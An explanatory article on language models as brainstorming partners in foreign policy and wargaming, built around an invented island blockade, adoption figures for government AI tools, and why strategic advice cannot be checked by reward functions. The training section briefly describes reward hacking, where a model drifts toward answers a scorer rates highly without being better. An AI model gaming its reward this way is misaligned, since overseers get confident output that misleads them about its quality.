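# AI models as brainstorming partners in foreign policy and military wargaming

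## What does an AI brainstorming partner do in foreign policy and wargaming?

In foreign policy, an AI brainstorming partner is a language model that officials, analysts or wargame designers use to consider more possibilities before anyone decides. They ask it why a rival government might be behaving as it is, what options a meeting has overlooked, how a plan could go wrong or how a crisis exercise might open, and then they sort through the replies. Diplomats and soldiers did all this long before computers, in staff meetings, written estimates and wargames (structured exercises in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis and face the consequences). A model produces suggestions quickly and cheaply. Sorting them is the hard part, because officials rarely learn what a rejected option would have led to.

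### Language models

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that continues or replies to whatever text a user gives it. It calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous body of writing and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit. They then adjust it further so that its continuations read as useful answers to requests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are all products of this kind. Current versions can also search documents and write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer.

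The program usually picks among several probable words, so the same question asked twice can produce two different answers. This is useful for generating many ideas but not for getting one consistent verdict. The answers also depend on which associations were common in the training text. WBHM's radio report *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* includes an example from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS said that his colleagues had asked a model about deterrence in the Arctic. It connected "deterrence" with policing and "Arctic" with snow, and wrote about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. Jensen attributed the mistake to the internet having more cat videos than discussions of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The report dates from the time of GPT-4o, and a model of late 2026 would probably not make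 such an obvious mistake, but a reply can still miss what a specialist means by a word in a way that others wouldn't notice.

A user can also give the model a persona, which is a written character or role to adopt, such as a cautious finance minister or an admiral who lost a ship in the last war. The persona is only more text for the model to continue, and it doesn't give the model any private knowledge of how a real admiral thinks.

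### A blockade, and a game about it

In an invented crisis, Lorrin is an island state that imports nearly all its fuel. Its larger neighbour, Kasmar, declares a "safety inspection zone" around the island, and Kasmar's coastguard starts turning tankers back. Nobody has fired a shot, but Lorrin has only about five weeks of fuel. The foreign ministry of a third country, which has a modest navy and trades with both sides, must choose what to recommend to its government: a naval convoy to escort tankers through the zone, sanctions on Kasmar, or waiting in the hope that Kasmar gives up because of mediation or the expense of maintaining the zone.

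At this stage "convoy" is only a word. To turn it into a course of action, the military term for an option detailed enough to compare with others, the staff must write down how many warships would go, what their captains may do if a patrol boat blocks the channel, when the first tanker would dock, and what happens if it has to turn round. For sanctions, they must work out which banks and partner governments would be involved and whether the measures would have any effect within five weeks. Even waiting needs a date and a sign that would end the wait.

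Suppose the ministry decides to play the crisis out as a wargame. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, a CSIS essay from about 2023 by Jensen and two co-authors, quotes a UK Ministry of Defence manual that calls wargames "structured but intellectually liberating safe-to-fail environments". Jensen and his co-authors say that any game centres on its scenario, or starting story, its roles, and the choices players have to make. The scenario affects the outcome more than newcomers expect. They complain that American design teams drift towards the worst case. A game may begin with China fully mobilised and committed to war and the United States out of position, and China then always wins. The Lorrin game would have the same problem if its designers wrote Kasmar as a country already resolved to sink tankers.

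The designers give Kasmar mixed motives. One team plays the ministry, another plays Kasmar's leadership and a third plays the government of Lorrin. A control group runs the game and opens the turn with an inject, which is a new event or piece of information introduced during play. In this inject, Kasmar's coastguard has boarded a tanker and detained the crew. The ministry team argues for forty minutes and writes down its move. Two frigates will escort three tankers through the northern channel, and the ambassador will tell Kasmar the route beforehand. In another room, Kasmar's players order patrol boats into the same channel and offer to free the crew in return for talks.

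The control group now decides the combined result of these moves. It might roll dice and look up the result in a table, follow a rulebook or rely on its own expertise. Here it rules that two tankers get through and that the third turns back after colliding with a patrol boat, for which each side blames the other. The next turn starts from that outcome. Three days have passed, insurers have doubled their premiums, and all three teams must decide again.

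After a few turns, play stops and the players explain in a debrief what they thought was going on. Perhaps Kasmar's team sent the patrol boats because it took the advance notice of the route for a trap, which nobody could have learned from the list of moves. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call the debrief analytically essential because much of a game's value lies in how and why people reached their decisions, especially when they play it only once or twice.

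### What the games are for

Some wargames exist to teach. If the ministry runs the Lorrin game for new diplomats, it succeeds when they get better at handling a crisis, and a somewhat implausible ruling about the third tanker does little harm. Panda and Reddie distinguish these games from analytical ones, which people run to answer a question. Many analytical games explore a problem that is new to everyone, and Panda and Reddie give the example of recent games about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. A single play of an exploratory Lorrin game might be enough to produce a list of things the staff had not thought about, such as who insures the tankers or what the ministry would say if Lorrin's own government asked it to stay away.

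Testing a hypothesis requires playing a game many times. Say the ministry wants to know whether advance notice of a convoy's route makes the other side more likely to obstruct it. It would need dozens of groups to play Kasmar, with half given the notice and everything else held the same, and would then count how many in each half send out the patrol boats. Panda and Reddie observe that designers increasingly build games for repeated play. But a typical analytical game for the US government costs anywhere from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, according to the CSIS essay, and the officials whose judgement is most worth studying are the least able to spare a day. These constraints explain much of the interest in software that could take a player's place.

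Designers also have to decide how players may act. In a game with fixed moves, the ministry team chooses between a convoy, sanctions and waiting. Results are easy to count and compare, but players can't do anything the designer didn't imagine. In an open-ended wargame, players state their moves in their own words. A team may propose that a neutral relief agency charter the tankers, and the control group must work out what would happen. Older software could process only the moves its programmers had listed. Language models accept free text, which is why systems such as Snow Globe now use them to run open-ended games. It is disputed whether a game played only by models has any bearing on human behaviour. Panda and Reddie argue that it yields data about language models, not people.

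### Four jobs for one model

An official working on Lorrin in the ministry can use an AI model to suggest ideas, play a role, rule on moves in a game or recommend a decision. A mistake has different consequences for her in each case.

She might want possible reasons why Kasmar chose this month, ways to get fuel to the island without warships, or unexamined assumptions in the sanctions plan. She can ask for thirty ideas and discard twenty-eight. If her colleagues had missed one of the remaining two, the quarter of an hour was well spent. The bad ideas waste only reading time, as long as someone in the office can recognise them as bad.

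Errors matter more in role-play. She might give the model the persona of Kasmar's navy minister and try out the ambassador's message on it. Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, told WBHM that he foresees simulations of leaders such as Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping that diplomats could use to test their responses to a crisis. One good line in thirty is not enough here, because the diplomats will draw lessons from the whole performance. If the portrayal is fluent but wrong, they will go into the real talks with false expectations of their opponent.

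A ruling is even harder to discard. If the control group lets the model decide whether the third tanker gets through, all three teams are bound by the answer until the game ends, and much of the debrief will be about choices the ruling forced on them. A recommendation requires the most judgement. Telling the minister that the convoy is best means forecasting where each course of action leads and weighing hardship in Lorrin against danger to sailors, which is a political judgement on which reasonable people differ.

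A brainstorming partner's proper job is to suggest ideas, but any account of it should also cover the other jobs, because offices move gradually from one to the next without new software or a change of policy. An official types "What have we missed?" and gets a list. She asks how Kasmar's navy minister would react to the fourth item, then whether the tankers would make it, and then, because the paper is due in the morning, which option looks best. Each question follows naturally from the one before. Even the original list was to a small degree a recommendation, since a tired reader gives the top item more thought than the ninth, and an option missing from the list may never reach her own minister.

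Something similar seems to be happening to whole institutions. WBHM describes foreign ministries that first used AI for chores such as speech-writing and then turned to it for help with high-stakes decisions. C. Raja Mohan expects in his *Indian Express* column *AI is changing national security bureaucracy* that as these systems generate policy options and model crisis responses, "the temptation to let them decide will grow". Official language does little to distinguish the jobs. When the Pentagon gave its staff three companies' models side by side, Lopez wrote in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article for the department's own news service, that users could now get "a first, second and third opinion". An opinion is closer to advice than to a list of possibilities. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, had told the same workforce that AI should be their "teammate",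 a word that could cover any of the four jobs.

In April 2026, Amy Ritualo, the US State Department's acting chief data and AI officer, said that AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little prompting, might stress-test policies but would not make foreign policy decisions. She also said that employees are responsible for the outcomes of what the tools do. FedScoop reported her remarks in *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026). The distinction between testing and deciding is clear when somebody signs the decision but less clear before then, because "stress-testing" a convoy plan could mean listing objections to it or announcing that it would fail.

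### How many officials have these tools

By late 2026, a very large number of US military and civilian defense workers were using AI models. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its secure platform for commercial models, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and added ChatGPT and Grok around the end of August 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, *Fortune*). In its release on Grok, the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, counted over 1.7 million unique users since the platform's launch. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that a senior official claimed that weekly figure a few weeks later. Either use grew very quickly after the new models arrived, or the department counted users differently.

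American diplomats have StateChat, which the State Department deployed in 2024 and which had more than 62,000 users by June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept. Releases GenAI Playbook*. That is a little over three-quarters of the staff, based on the workforce figure of 80,000 in Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. The department's "98 per cent adoption" is a share of diplomatic posts, not people. The fund, a federal body describing its own $18.2 million investment in the project, says the tool saves users an average of two hours a week, mainly in research and drafting. The department's playbook is slightly less positive. In its survey, 90 per cent of regular users reported saving time, but a leading complaint among the rest was that checking the answers took longer than doing the task by hand, according to IBTimes UK's *US State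 Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook*.

Both platforms handle sensitive but unclassified material. An officer could use GenAI.mil to think about blockades in general, but not to work on a real convoy plan that drew on secret intelligence. User counts also don't show what people use the models for. Most of the uses that the two departments describe are office work, such as drafting, summarising, logistics and market research. Nobody has published how much of the traffic is brainstorming about policy. Oversight is also thin. Congressional auditors found that the Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI use had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

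Some leaders consult models themselves. In the summer of 2026, ChinaTalk's *$25k Contest*, which announced a competition to design tests for strategic advice, noted that Sweden's prime minister used AI models for second opinions on policy and that the German chancellor was using his personal laptop to try them on draft legislation. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built his own assistant, which keeps a structured memory of what it processes. Mohan reports that Balakrishnan calls it an invaluable research assistant and does not dare switch it off.

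Less is public about Britain. WBHM mentions British work on AI for planning negotiation scenarios. The Foreign Office was asked in Parliament whether it used any Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run. It replied on 2 December 2026 that it offers staff no such generative models on its cloud platforms, but did not name the models that staff do have (UK Parliament, *China: Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, found through a freedom of information request that the Ministry of Defence keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify what the models produce. The ministry therefore could not easily say how far AI has entered its policy work.

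## Why can no program check whether strategic advice was good?

British defence staff who have to verify a model's answers can look up a treaty date or a frigate's range, but not whether "send the convoy" is good advice. The companies that build the models have the same problem, because one of their most productive training methods needs a reliable score for every answer.

### How a model learns from a score

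That method is reinforcement learning. For each question, the model gives an answer, a reward function (a rule that turns the answer into a number) scores it, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This works without anyone showing the model how to reach a good answer, as long as the scores are accurate.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes the cycle. For each maths question, the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program compared the final result, which the model had to put in a box, with the known solution. For programming questions, software ran the model's code on prepared test cases. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the others to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely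 the rewards vary.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer about +1.7 and each wrong one about -0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the four right answers and less likely to produce that of the other twelve. After 10,400 rounds of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million scored answers, the model's success rate on a 2024 American school mathematics competition had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. These results are old for this field, but developers still use the method.

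Engineers call this kind of score a verifiable reward, meaning that a program can compute it by checking the output against a known answer or test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the areas where such rewards exist, including proofs that software such as Lean can check step by step, code with unit tests (short programs that run the code on set inputs and check the results), facts in a database, and games with a winner. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training, adds that these checks take almost no resources to run, give the same score every time and are unaffected by flattery.

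Even a good check may be able to show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. Code that fails a unit test is wrong, but code that passes may still contain a fault that no test covers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore treats passing the public tests as necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

When no program can check an answer, developers often train a second model to predict which of two answers is better, and use its prediction as the reward. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness scorer on 66,000 pairs of answers, after an earlier DeepSeek model had picked the better answer in each pair. Training can exploit a scorer's weaknesses, so that the model drifts towards answers that earn high scores without being better, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps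 of its final training stage, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek calls large-scale reinforcement learning without a reliable reward an open challenge, and gives writing as an example. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the same "verification gap" in open-ended tasks, which developers try to narrow with rubrics, or written lists of criteria.

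No program can check whether strategic advice was good, so training has to rely on a scorer's judgement. If the scorer gives higher marks to confident, well-organised memos, training will produce them, whether or not the advice in them would work.

Some of what a model learns from mathematics probably carries over to strategy, since working out what a plan requires is partly arithmetic and logic. *DeepSeek-R1* offers weak evidence that the carry-over is limited. One round of training on reasoning problems raised the model's score in a mathematics competition from 59 to 74 per cent, but on two tests of open-ended requests, one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Neither test is about strategy, and newer models may behave differently.

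### What a checker would need to know

Decision theory has a standard formula for the value of an option:

V(a) = E[U(Y(a))]

Here *a* is an option, such as the convoy to Lorrin, and Y(a) is the outcome that would follow if the ministry chose it. U, for utility, is a number that measures how good or bad that outcome is. E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Good advice picks the option with the highest value, so a program that graded the advice would need everything on the right-hand side.

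To check the advice, a program would have to compare the outcomes of the different options, and it would get at most one of them. If the ministry sends the convoy, it sees what follows but never sees what sanctions or waiting would have led to (the counterfactuals). Nobody can rerun the same week in Lorrin with a different choice, the way a programmer can run two versions of a program on the same input. Even the outcome that does occur is hard to interpret. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, point out that the consequences of a diplomatic decision may take months or years to unfold and are hard to trace to any single choice.

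Knowing how a crisis ended doesn't reveal how dangerous it was. In 1962 the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and imposed a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles without a war. President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even, according to Hellman's chapter *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, which applies engineers' methods to nuclear deterrence. The World Economic Forum's *The Cuban missile crisis at 50* (2012) describes a 1987 meeting between scholars and Kennedy's surviving advisers. Robert McNamara, his defense secretary, said he had thought the chance of nuclear war might be one in 50. Douglas Dillon, his treasury secretary, had thought it was about zero. Kennedy was speaking of war in general, which may explain part of the gap between his estimate and theirs. But McNamara and Dillon were both estimating the chance of nuclear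 war, and twenty-five years after the crisis ended peacefully, they still could not tell which of them had been right.

Early in the Cuban missile crisis, most of Kennedy's circle favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. They also did not know that the Soviet Union had 100 tactical nuclear weapons on the island, which the local commander could have fired without further codes or orders from Moscow, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*. Hellman writes that news of these weapons came out only in 1992, and that McNamara then rated the danger much higher. Anyone grading the advice to invade in 1963 would not have known about the weapons that made it so dangerous. In the Lorrin crisis, the missing fact might be a secret order to Kasmar's captains to fire on any warship. Pozniak and Sania note that governments also misrepresent their actions and preferences on purpose,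 so a checker would need some information that an opponent is trying to hide.

The opponent also adapts. Kasmar's leaders will study the first convoy and may mine the channel before the second, whereas a maths problem will have the same answer tomorrow. If they learn which model the ministry consults, they can ask it the same questions and prepare for the likely advice. Opponents adapt in chess too, but the rules stay fixed and a program can play millions of games.

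Crises that could lead to nuclear war are too few to average over. Hellman observes that nobody has used nuclear weapons in a war in which more than one country had them. He starts the era of nuclear deterrence in 1955 and compares the sixty-six years that followed to a coin landing on tails sixty-six times in a row. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of sixty-six years without one would be about 52 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be about 94 per cent. The record is compatible with both risks, although one is ten times the other. It is strong evidence against a risk of 10 per cent a year, which would give such a run only about a 0.1 per cent chance.

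Hellman studies near misses to get more evidence from the historical record. In one, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him out of it. Hellman considers about 25 per cent a reasonable estimate of the chance that the torpedo would be used, though he says nobody can assign a precise probability. He puts the overall risk of deterrence failing at about 1 per cent a year. These estimates may well be sensible, but they come from judgement, so a program that used them to mark advice would be comparing one judgement with another.

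### Two officials with the same forecast

The utility U is missing for a different reason: people want different things. Pozniak and Sania list security, legitimacy, economic advantage and political survival at home as aims a government may pursue all at once, and conclude that "Defining success is therefore partly a political act." Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, likewise acknowledge that such decisions often have no objectively correct answer.

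Better forecasting would not remove this problem. Suppose that everyone in the ministry accepts the same invented probabilities for Lorrin:

| Option | Blockade ends | Blockade lasts | War |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convoy | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Sanctions | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

An end to the blockade scores 0 and a war scores -10. One official considers a lasting blockade bad but bearable, and gives it -1. Her scores are:

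- Convoy: 0.10 × (-10) = -1.00
- Sanctions: 0.38 × (-1) + 0.02 × (-10) = -0.58

Sanctions score higher than the convoy in her calculation. Her colleague once served in Lorrin and knows that its hospitals run on diesel, so he gives a lasting blockade a score of -4. The convoy still scores -1.00, but sanctions now score 0.38 × (-4) + 0.02 × (-10) = -1.72, so he recommends the convoy.

New intelligence about Kasmar's plans would not settle this dispute, because the two officials already agree on what is likely to happen. A program can do both officials' sums and find the tipping point, a score of about -2.1 for a lasting blockade. This would help the officials stop arguing about frigates and discuss whether a lasting blockade is more or less than about a fifth as bad as a war. But the program cannot answer that question. If a developer wrote -1 or -4 into a reward function, training would turn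 one official's political preference into the model's standard advice.

### What a quiet convoy proves

In a real crisis, people would also disagree about the probabilities. Given the first official's values, the convoy is better than sanctions only if its risk of war is below 5.8 per cent. Suppose half the ministry's analysts put the risk at 1 per cent and the other half at 30 per cent. The ministry sends the convoy, and it passes without incident. The analysts who said 1 per cent will feel vindicated, although there was a 70 per cent chance of avoiding war even if the others were right.

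The quiet passage gives them very little support. It had a probability of 0.99 if they were right and 0.70 if their colleagues were. Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies the odds between the two views by 0.99/0.70, or about 1.4. If the odds were even beforehand, they are now about 59 to 41. Lundgren (2018) applies the theorem to the risk of nuclear war in *What Are the Odds* and stresses that it yields new estimates even from little evidence. Here the new estimate is close to the old one. Averaged over the two views, the risk of war from a convoy drops from 15.5 per cent to 13.0 per cent. That is still more than twice the first official's limit, so by her values the convoy would look too risky even after it had succeeded.

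Nine quiet convoys in a row would move the odds past 20 to 1 if the danger stayed the same each time, but Kasmar would be learning from every convoy, so the danger could change. A single war would move the odds by a factor of 30 towards the analysts who said 30 per cent. Even that would not prove the analysts who said 1 per cent wrong, since events with that probability sometimes happen.

A reward function based on results would have the same weakness. Suppose the true risk of war was 30 per cent, and the function gave 1 for a quiet passage and 0 for a war. It would then give full marks to reckless advice seven times out of ten. Lucky guesses mattered little in DeepSeek's mathematics training because there were millions of scored answers, but a foreign ministry may face only a handful of comparable crises in a generation. Forecasting scores avoid part of the problem by pooling many questions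 whose answers become known, but the answer to "What would sanctions have done?" never does.

### Does history supply the missing checks?

Governments have imposed blockades and sanctions for a very long time, and scholars have collected the sanctions cases and counted the successes. That makes sanctions a fair test of whether a program could grade new advice against the record.

Scholars' counts of how often sanctions work differ widely. A study by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott found that sanctions had worked in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* reports that the political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of those 40 successes. He argued that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of them, and that in eight the target never made the concessions. His count lowers the success rate from about a third to about 4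 per cent. Pape and Elliott continued the dispute in the journal *International Security*, in exchanges including *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Two decades later, CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) reported an academic consensus that sanctions bring some meaningful change in behaviour in about 40 per cent of cases. A program's grade for the advice "sanctions will probably bring results" would therefore depend heavily on which count it used.

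More careful archival work would probably narrow the gap but not close it. When a country gives way under both sanctions and the threat of force, crediting the sanctions means knowing what the threat alone would have achieved, which is another counterfactual. Scholars must also decide what success means. In *Economic Sanctions and US Power*, Elliott measures success by instrumental goals and leaves out symbolic and domestic political ones. Sanctions that a government imposed mainly to satisfy its voters could therefore count as a failure even if the voters were satisfied. Her later database has 204 observations, but she warns that the cases differ greatly, the statistical models omit important factors and the results are "difficult to generalize".

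Governments also did not choose these cases at random. A country that gives in to a threat of sanctions never appears in a list of imposed sanctions, and a government that expects sanctions to fail may not try them. The success rate among the remaining cases might therefore be a poor guide to Lorrin. Replaying a past crisis with a model as the adviser has another drawback, because the model's training data usually includes how the crisis ended.

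Historical counts can still help officials spot careless estimates. The Lorrin table gave sanctions a 60 per cent chance of ending the blockade, which is well above the highest of these counts. If that chance is lowered to 35 per cent and the other 25 points are added to the chance of a lasting blockade, the tipping point moves from -2.1 to about -1.3. The first official would still choose sanctions, but by a much smaller margin. The record was useful to her, although it didn't show which option was right.

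One piece of strategic advice can be much better than another even if nobody can ever prove it. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Betts answers ten arguments that strategy can't work in practice, including the claim that war is too complex and uncertain for it. He still considers the chances of carrying out any particular strategy successfully to be weak at best.

### What a program can check

ChinaTalk sees a rough way to measure models against known answers on tactical questions, and perhaps on operational ones, but calls the strategic end "wide open". Still, many questions within a strategic plan are about quantities. Lorrin has fuel for 35 days. If the nearest loading port were 4,200 nautical miles away, a tanker sailing at 14 knots would take twelve and a half days to arrive. If chartering the tankers and assembling the escort took another 25 days, the first delivery would arrive on day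 38, three days after the fuel ran out. A program can reject a plan that relies on this delivery without any theory of Kasmar's intentions.

A program can also check whether the frigates have the range for the trip, whether the harbour is deep enough for the tankers and how much fuel each ship must deliver to keep the power stations running. Given reliable intelligence, it can work out the force ratio in the channel, such as two frigates against six patrol boats. The meaning of that ratio is harder to judge, because it depends on the captains' orders and on how each side expects the other to react. Pozniak and Sania suggest breaking foreign policy work into small tasks like these checks, such as checking whether a draft cites its evidence faithfully or whether an option is legal, and returning responsibility to a person at every stage.

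Like unit tests, these checks can rule a plan out but can't show that it is wise. If the ministry finds tankers closer to Lorrin and brings the first delivery forward to day 30, the convoy plan passes the checks. But the officials must still judge how likely Kasmar is to open fire, and how much risk of war they would accept to keep Lorrin's hospitals running.

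## Which parts of geopolitical reasoning can be scored, and what do the scores miss?

An estimate of how likely Kasmar is to open fire is a forecast, so anyone can score it once the outcome is known. As other substitutes for the missing check, developers have one model grade another's memos against a rubric, have models play games that produce a winner, and replay past crises whose endings are known. All of these methods measure something real, but none of them grades the advice itself.

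### Forecasts

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose an analyst gives a probability of 0.7 that Kasmar's patrol boats will fire on a tanker this month. If they do, she scores (0.7 - 1)² = 0.09. If they don't, she scores (0.7 - 0)² = 0.49. One score means little, since she will get the worse score three times in ten even when her 0.7 is well founded. The average over hundreds of questions separates good forecasters from bad ones.

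The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 gets an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 both average 0.25, and no other forecast does as well as 0.7. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. A developer can therefore use the negative of the Brier score as a reward. Training then works much as it does for maths problems, except that the answer comes from what later happens in the world.

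*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains models daily on forecasts that can be scored the next day. Each evening it collects questions from 72 websites and keeps about 500, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. A model searches the web and gives a probability, four times for each question. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes and uses them to compute rewards and update the model. After eight days, three small open models had generally become more accurate and better at stating probabilities, as measured on 500 questions that every daily version answered. On a separate benchmark, some of the trained models beat GPT-5.4 with web search on some days.

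The system discarded an average of 35.65 per cent of the questions because no answer could be retrieved on schedule. Governments often postpone things or are slow to confirm them, so a foreign ministry would probably lose many of the questions it cared about most. The models could also read prediction markets, where people bet on future events, so some of the improvement might have come from learning to look up other people's odds. Han and colleagues leave that question open.

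A brainstorming partner should name possibilities that nobody listed, which yes-or-no questions don't test. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions that come closer to this. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles, none later than April 2025, into questions with short answers, and kept 52,183 of the questions. One question, made the same way from a later article, asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The trained model had to give a name and a probability, and another model checked whether the name matched the correct answer. At one stage, more than 40 per cent of the selected questions contained their own answer. When the team trained the model without removing these leaks, it got worse at forecasting.

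Chandak and colleagues also found that a proper score can discourage guessing. In their version of the Brier score, unlike the usual one, higher is better. A guess with probability q scores 1 - (q - 1)² if it is right and -q² if it is wrong. A model that reports 0.1 for a one-in-ten hunch scores 0.19 if it is right and -0.01 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.01. Answering "Unknown" with a probability of 0 scores exactly 0, so the model gains almost nothing by offering the hunch. The model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 per cent of the time. When they added a full point for each right answer, which raises the average for the same hunch to 0.11, "Unknown" fell to about 4 per cent of answers. Rewarding only right answers didn't work either, because the model's probabilities became so bad that its Brier score would have been higher if it had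 never offered a guess.

Anyone who trains a brainstorming partner faces the same choice, since much of the reason for asking one is to hear unlikely possibilities. Chandak and colleagues' finished model had 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and it got a better Brier score than an open OpenAI model with 120 billion on 302 questions from the summer of 2025. But its answers were only a few words long. Chandak and colleagues left out long-form forecasts, such as an analyst's paper on what Kasmar will do next, because it is unclear how to grade them.

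### Forecasting over several weeks

Analysts revisit the same question as news comes in. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do the same, using a news archive limited to the articles available on each forecast date. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. On 230 later events, its Brier score, a measure of forecast error, fell from 0.731 to 0.626.

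Those figures are on a different scale from 0.09 and 0.49 because Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible answer. On their scale, a 0.7 forecast on a yes-or-no question would score 0.18 if right and 0.98 if wrong. Spreading the probability evenly over all the options scored 0.771 on their test. The untrained model was only slightly better than that, and the trained one was clearly better. A version that saw each training event on only one date scored 0.668. Training on several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome, which is when a ministry would most want them.

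The team also tested where the improvement came from. They gave several readers, including models from other companies, the articles that the trained and untrained models had found. The readers scored only 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained model's articles than with the untrained model's. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. So most of the gain came from turning evidence into a sensible probability, and little from finding evidence that the untrained model had missed. The headline score therefore overstates how much this training would help an official who wants to know what her colleagues have overlooked.

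A sound scoring rule can still produce bad probabilities if the training algorithm mishandles the scores. The algorithm in *DeepSeek-R1* divided each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that Ye and colleagues prove distorts forecasts. If an event has a true chance of 0.7 and the model's forecasts are all close to 0.7, small differences between forecasts change their Brier scores more than twice as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this imbalance, so training gives too much weight to the cases where the event happened. Ye and colleagues' formula implies that training would then pull the model towards about 0.84. In their experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme, but the model's top answer was right about as often as before, so a ministry that checked only accuracy would miss the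 problem.

Even without the division, the trained model did worse than the Polymarket crowd. On a typical question, it gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability the crowd did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model to begin with, gave it about 70 per cent of the crowd's probability. Both models are behind the best ones of late 2026, so the gap with the crowd may be smaller now.

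Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a tournament series for AI systems. Han and colleagues mention work by Jeen, Aitchison and the company Mantic, who trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 resolved questions and notably improved its performance on the Metaculus benchmark. This shows that training on outcomes works for larger models too, but because the model is compared with its own earlier performance, the result doesn't show that it would beat a good human forecaster.

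### "If a convoy sails, will shots be fired?"

Suppose the ministry had an excellent forecaster, human or machine. It might ask how likely it is that shots will be fired within a month if a convoy sails, ask the same question for sanctions, and choose the option with the lower probability. Such conditional forecasts seem to let a forecaster act as an adviser.

The first problem is that the ministry can score only the forecast about the policy it chooses. If no convoy sails, the convoy question is void, and the forecaster is not penalized for even a badly wrong answer. Training on such questions would teach the model only about the policies that governments chose.

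Even accurate conditional forecasts can also mislead, because governments choose policies for reasons. Suppose Kasmar's leaders are equally likely to be ready to settle or ready to fight. The ministry has good intelligence on which is true, and it usually sends a convoy if they are ready to settle and imposes sanctions if they are not. The forecaster knows this habit but hasn't seen the intelligence.

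| Kasmar's leaders are | Ministry sends a convoy | Shots after a convoy | Shots after sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ready to settle | 80% of the time | 5% | 1% |
| Ready to fight | 10% of the time | 40% | 20% |

The convoy is more dangerous whether Kasmar is ready to settle or to fight. But eight out of nine convoys sail when Kasmar is ready to settle, so shots follow only 8.9 per cent of them. Sanctions mostly come when Kasmar is ready to fight, and shots follow 16.5 per cent of them. A forecaster who answers 0.089 for convoys and 0.165 for sanctions will get the best average Brier score possible without the intelligence, but those forecasts make the convoy look about half as dangerous as sanctions. If the ministry believed this and always sent convoys, shots would follow 22.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10.5 per cent if it always chose sanctions.

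Statisticians write the forecaster's number as P(shots | convoy), the chance of shots given that a convoy sails. The Brier score measures the accuracy of this number. The ministry needs P(shots | do(convoy)), the chance of shots if it sends a convoy whether or not its usual reasons for sending one apply. The first official needs this second number to apply her 5.8 per cent limit on the risk of war, because she is deciding whether to send the convoy.

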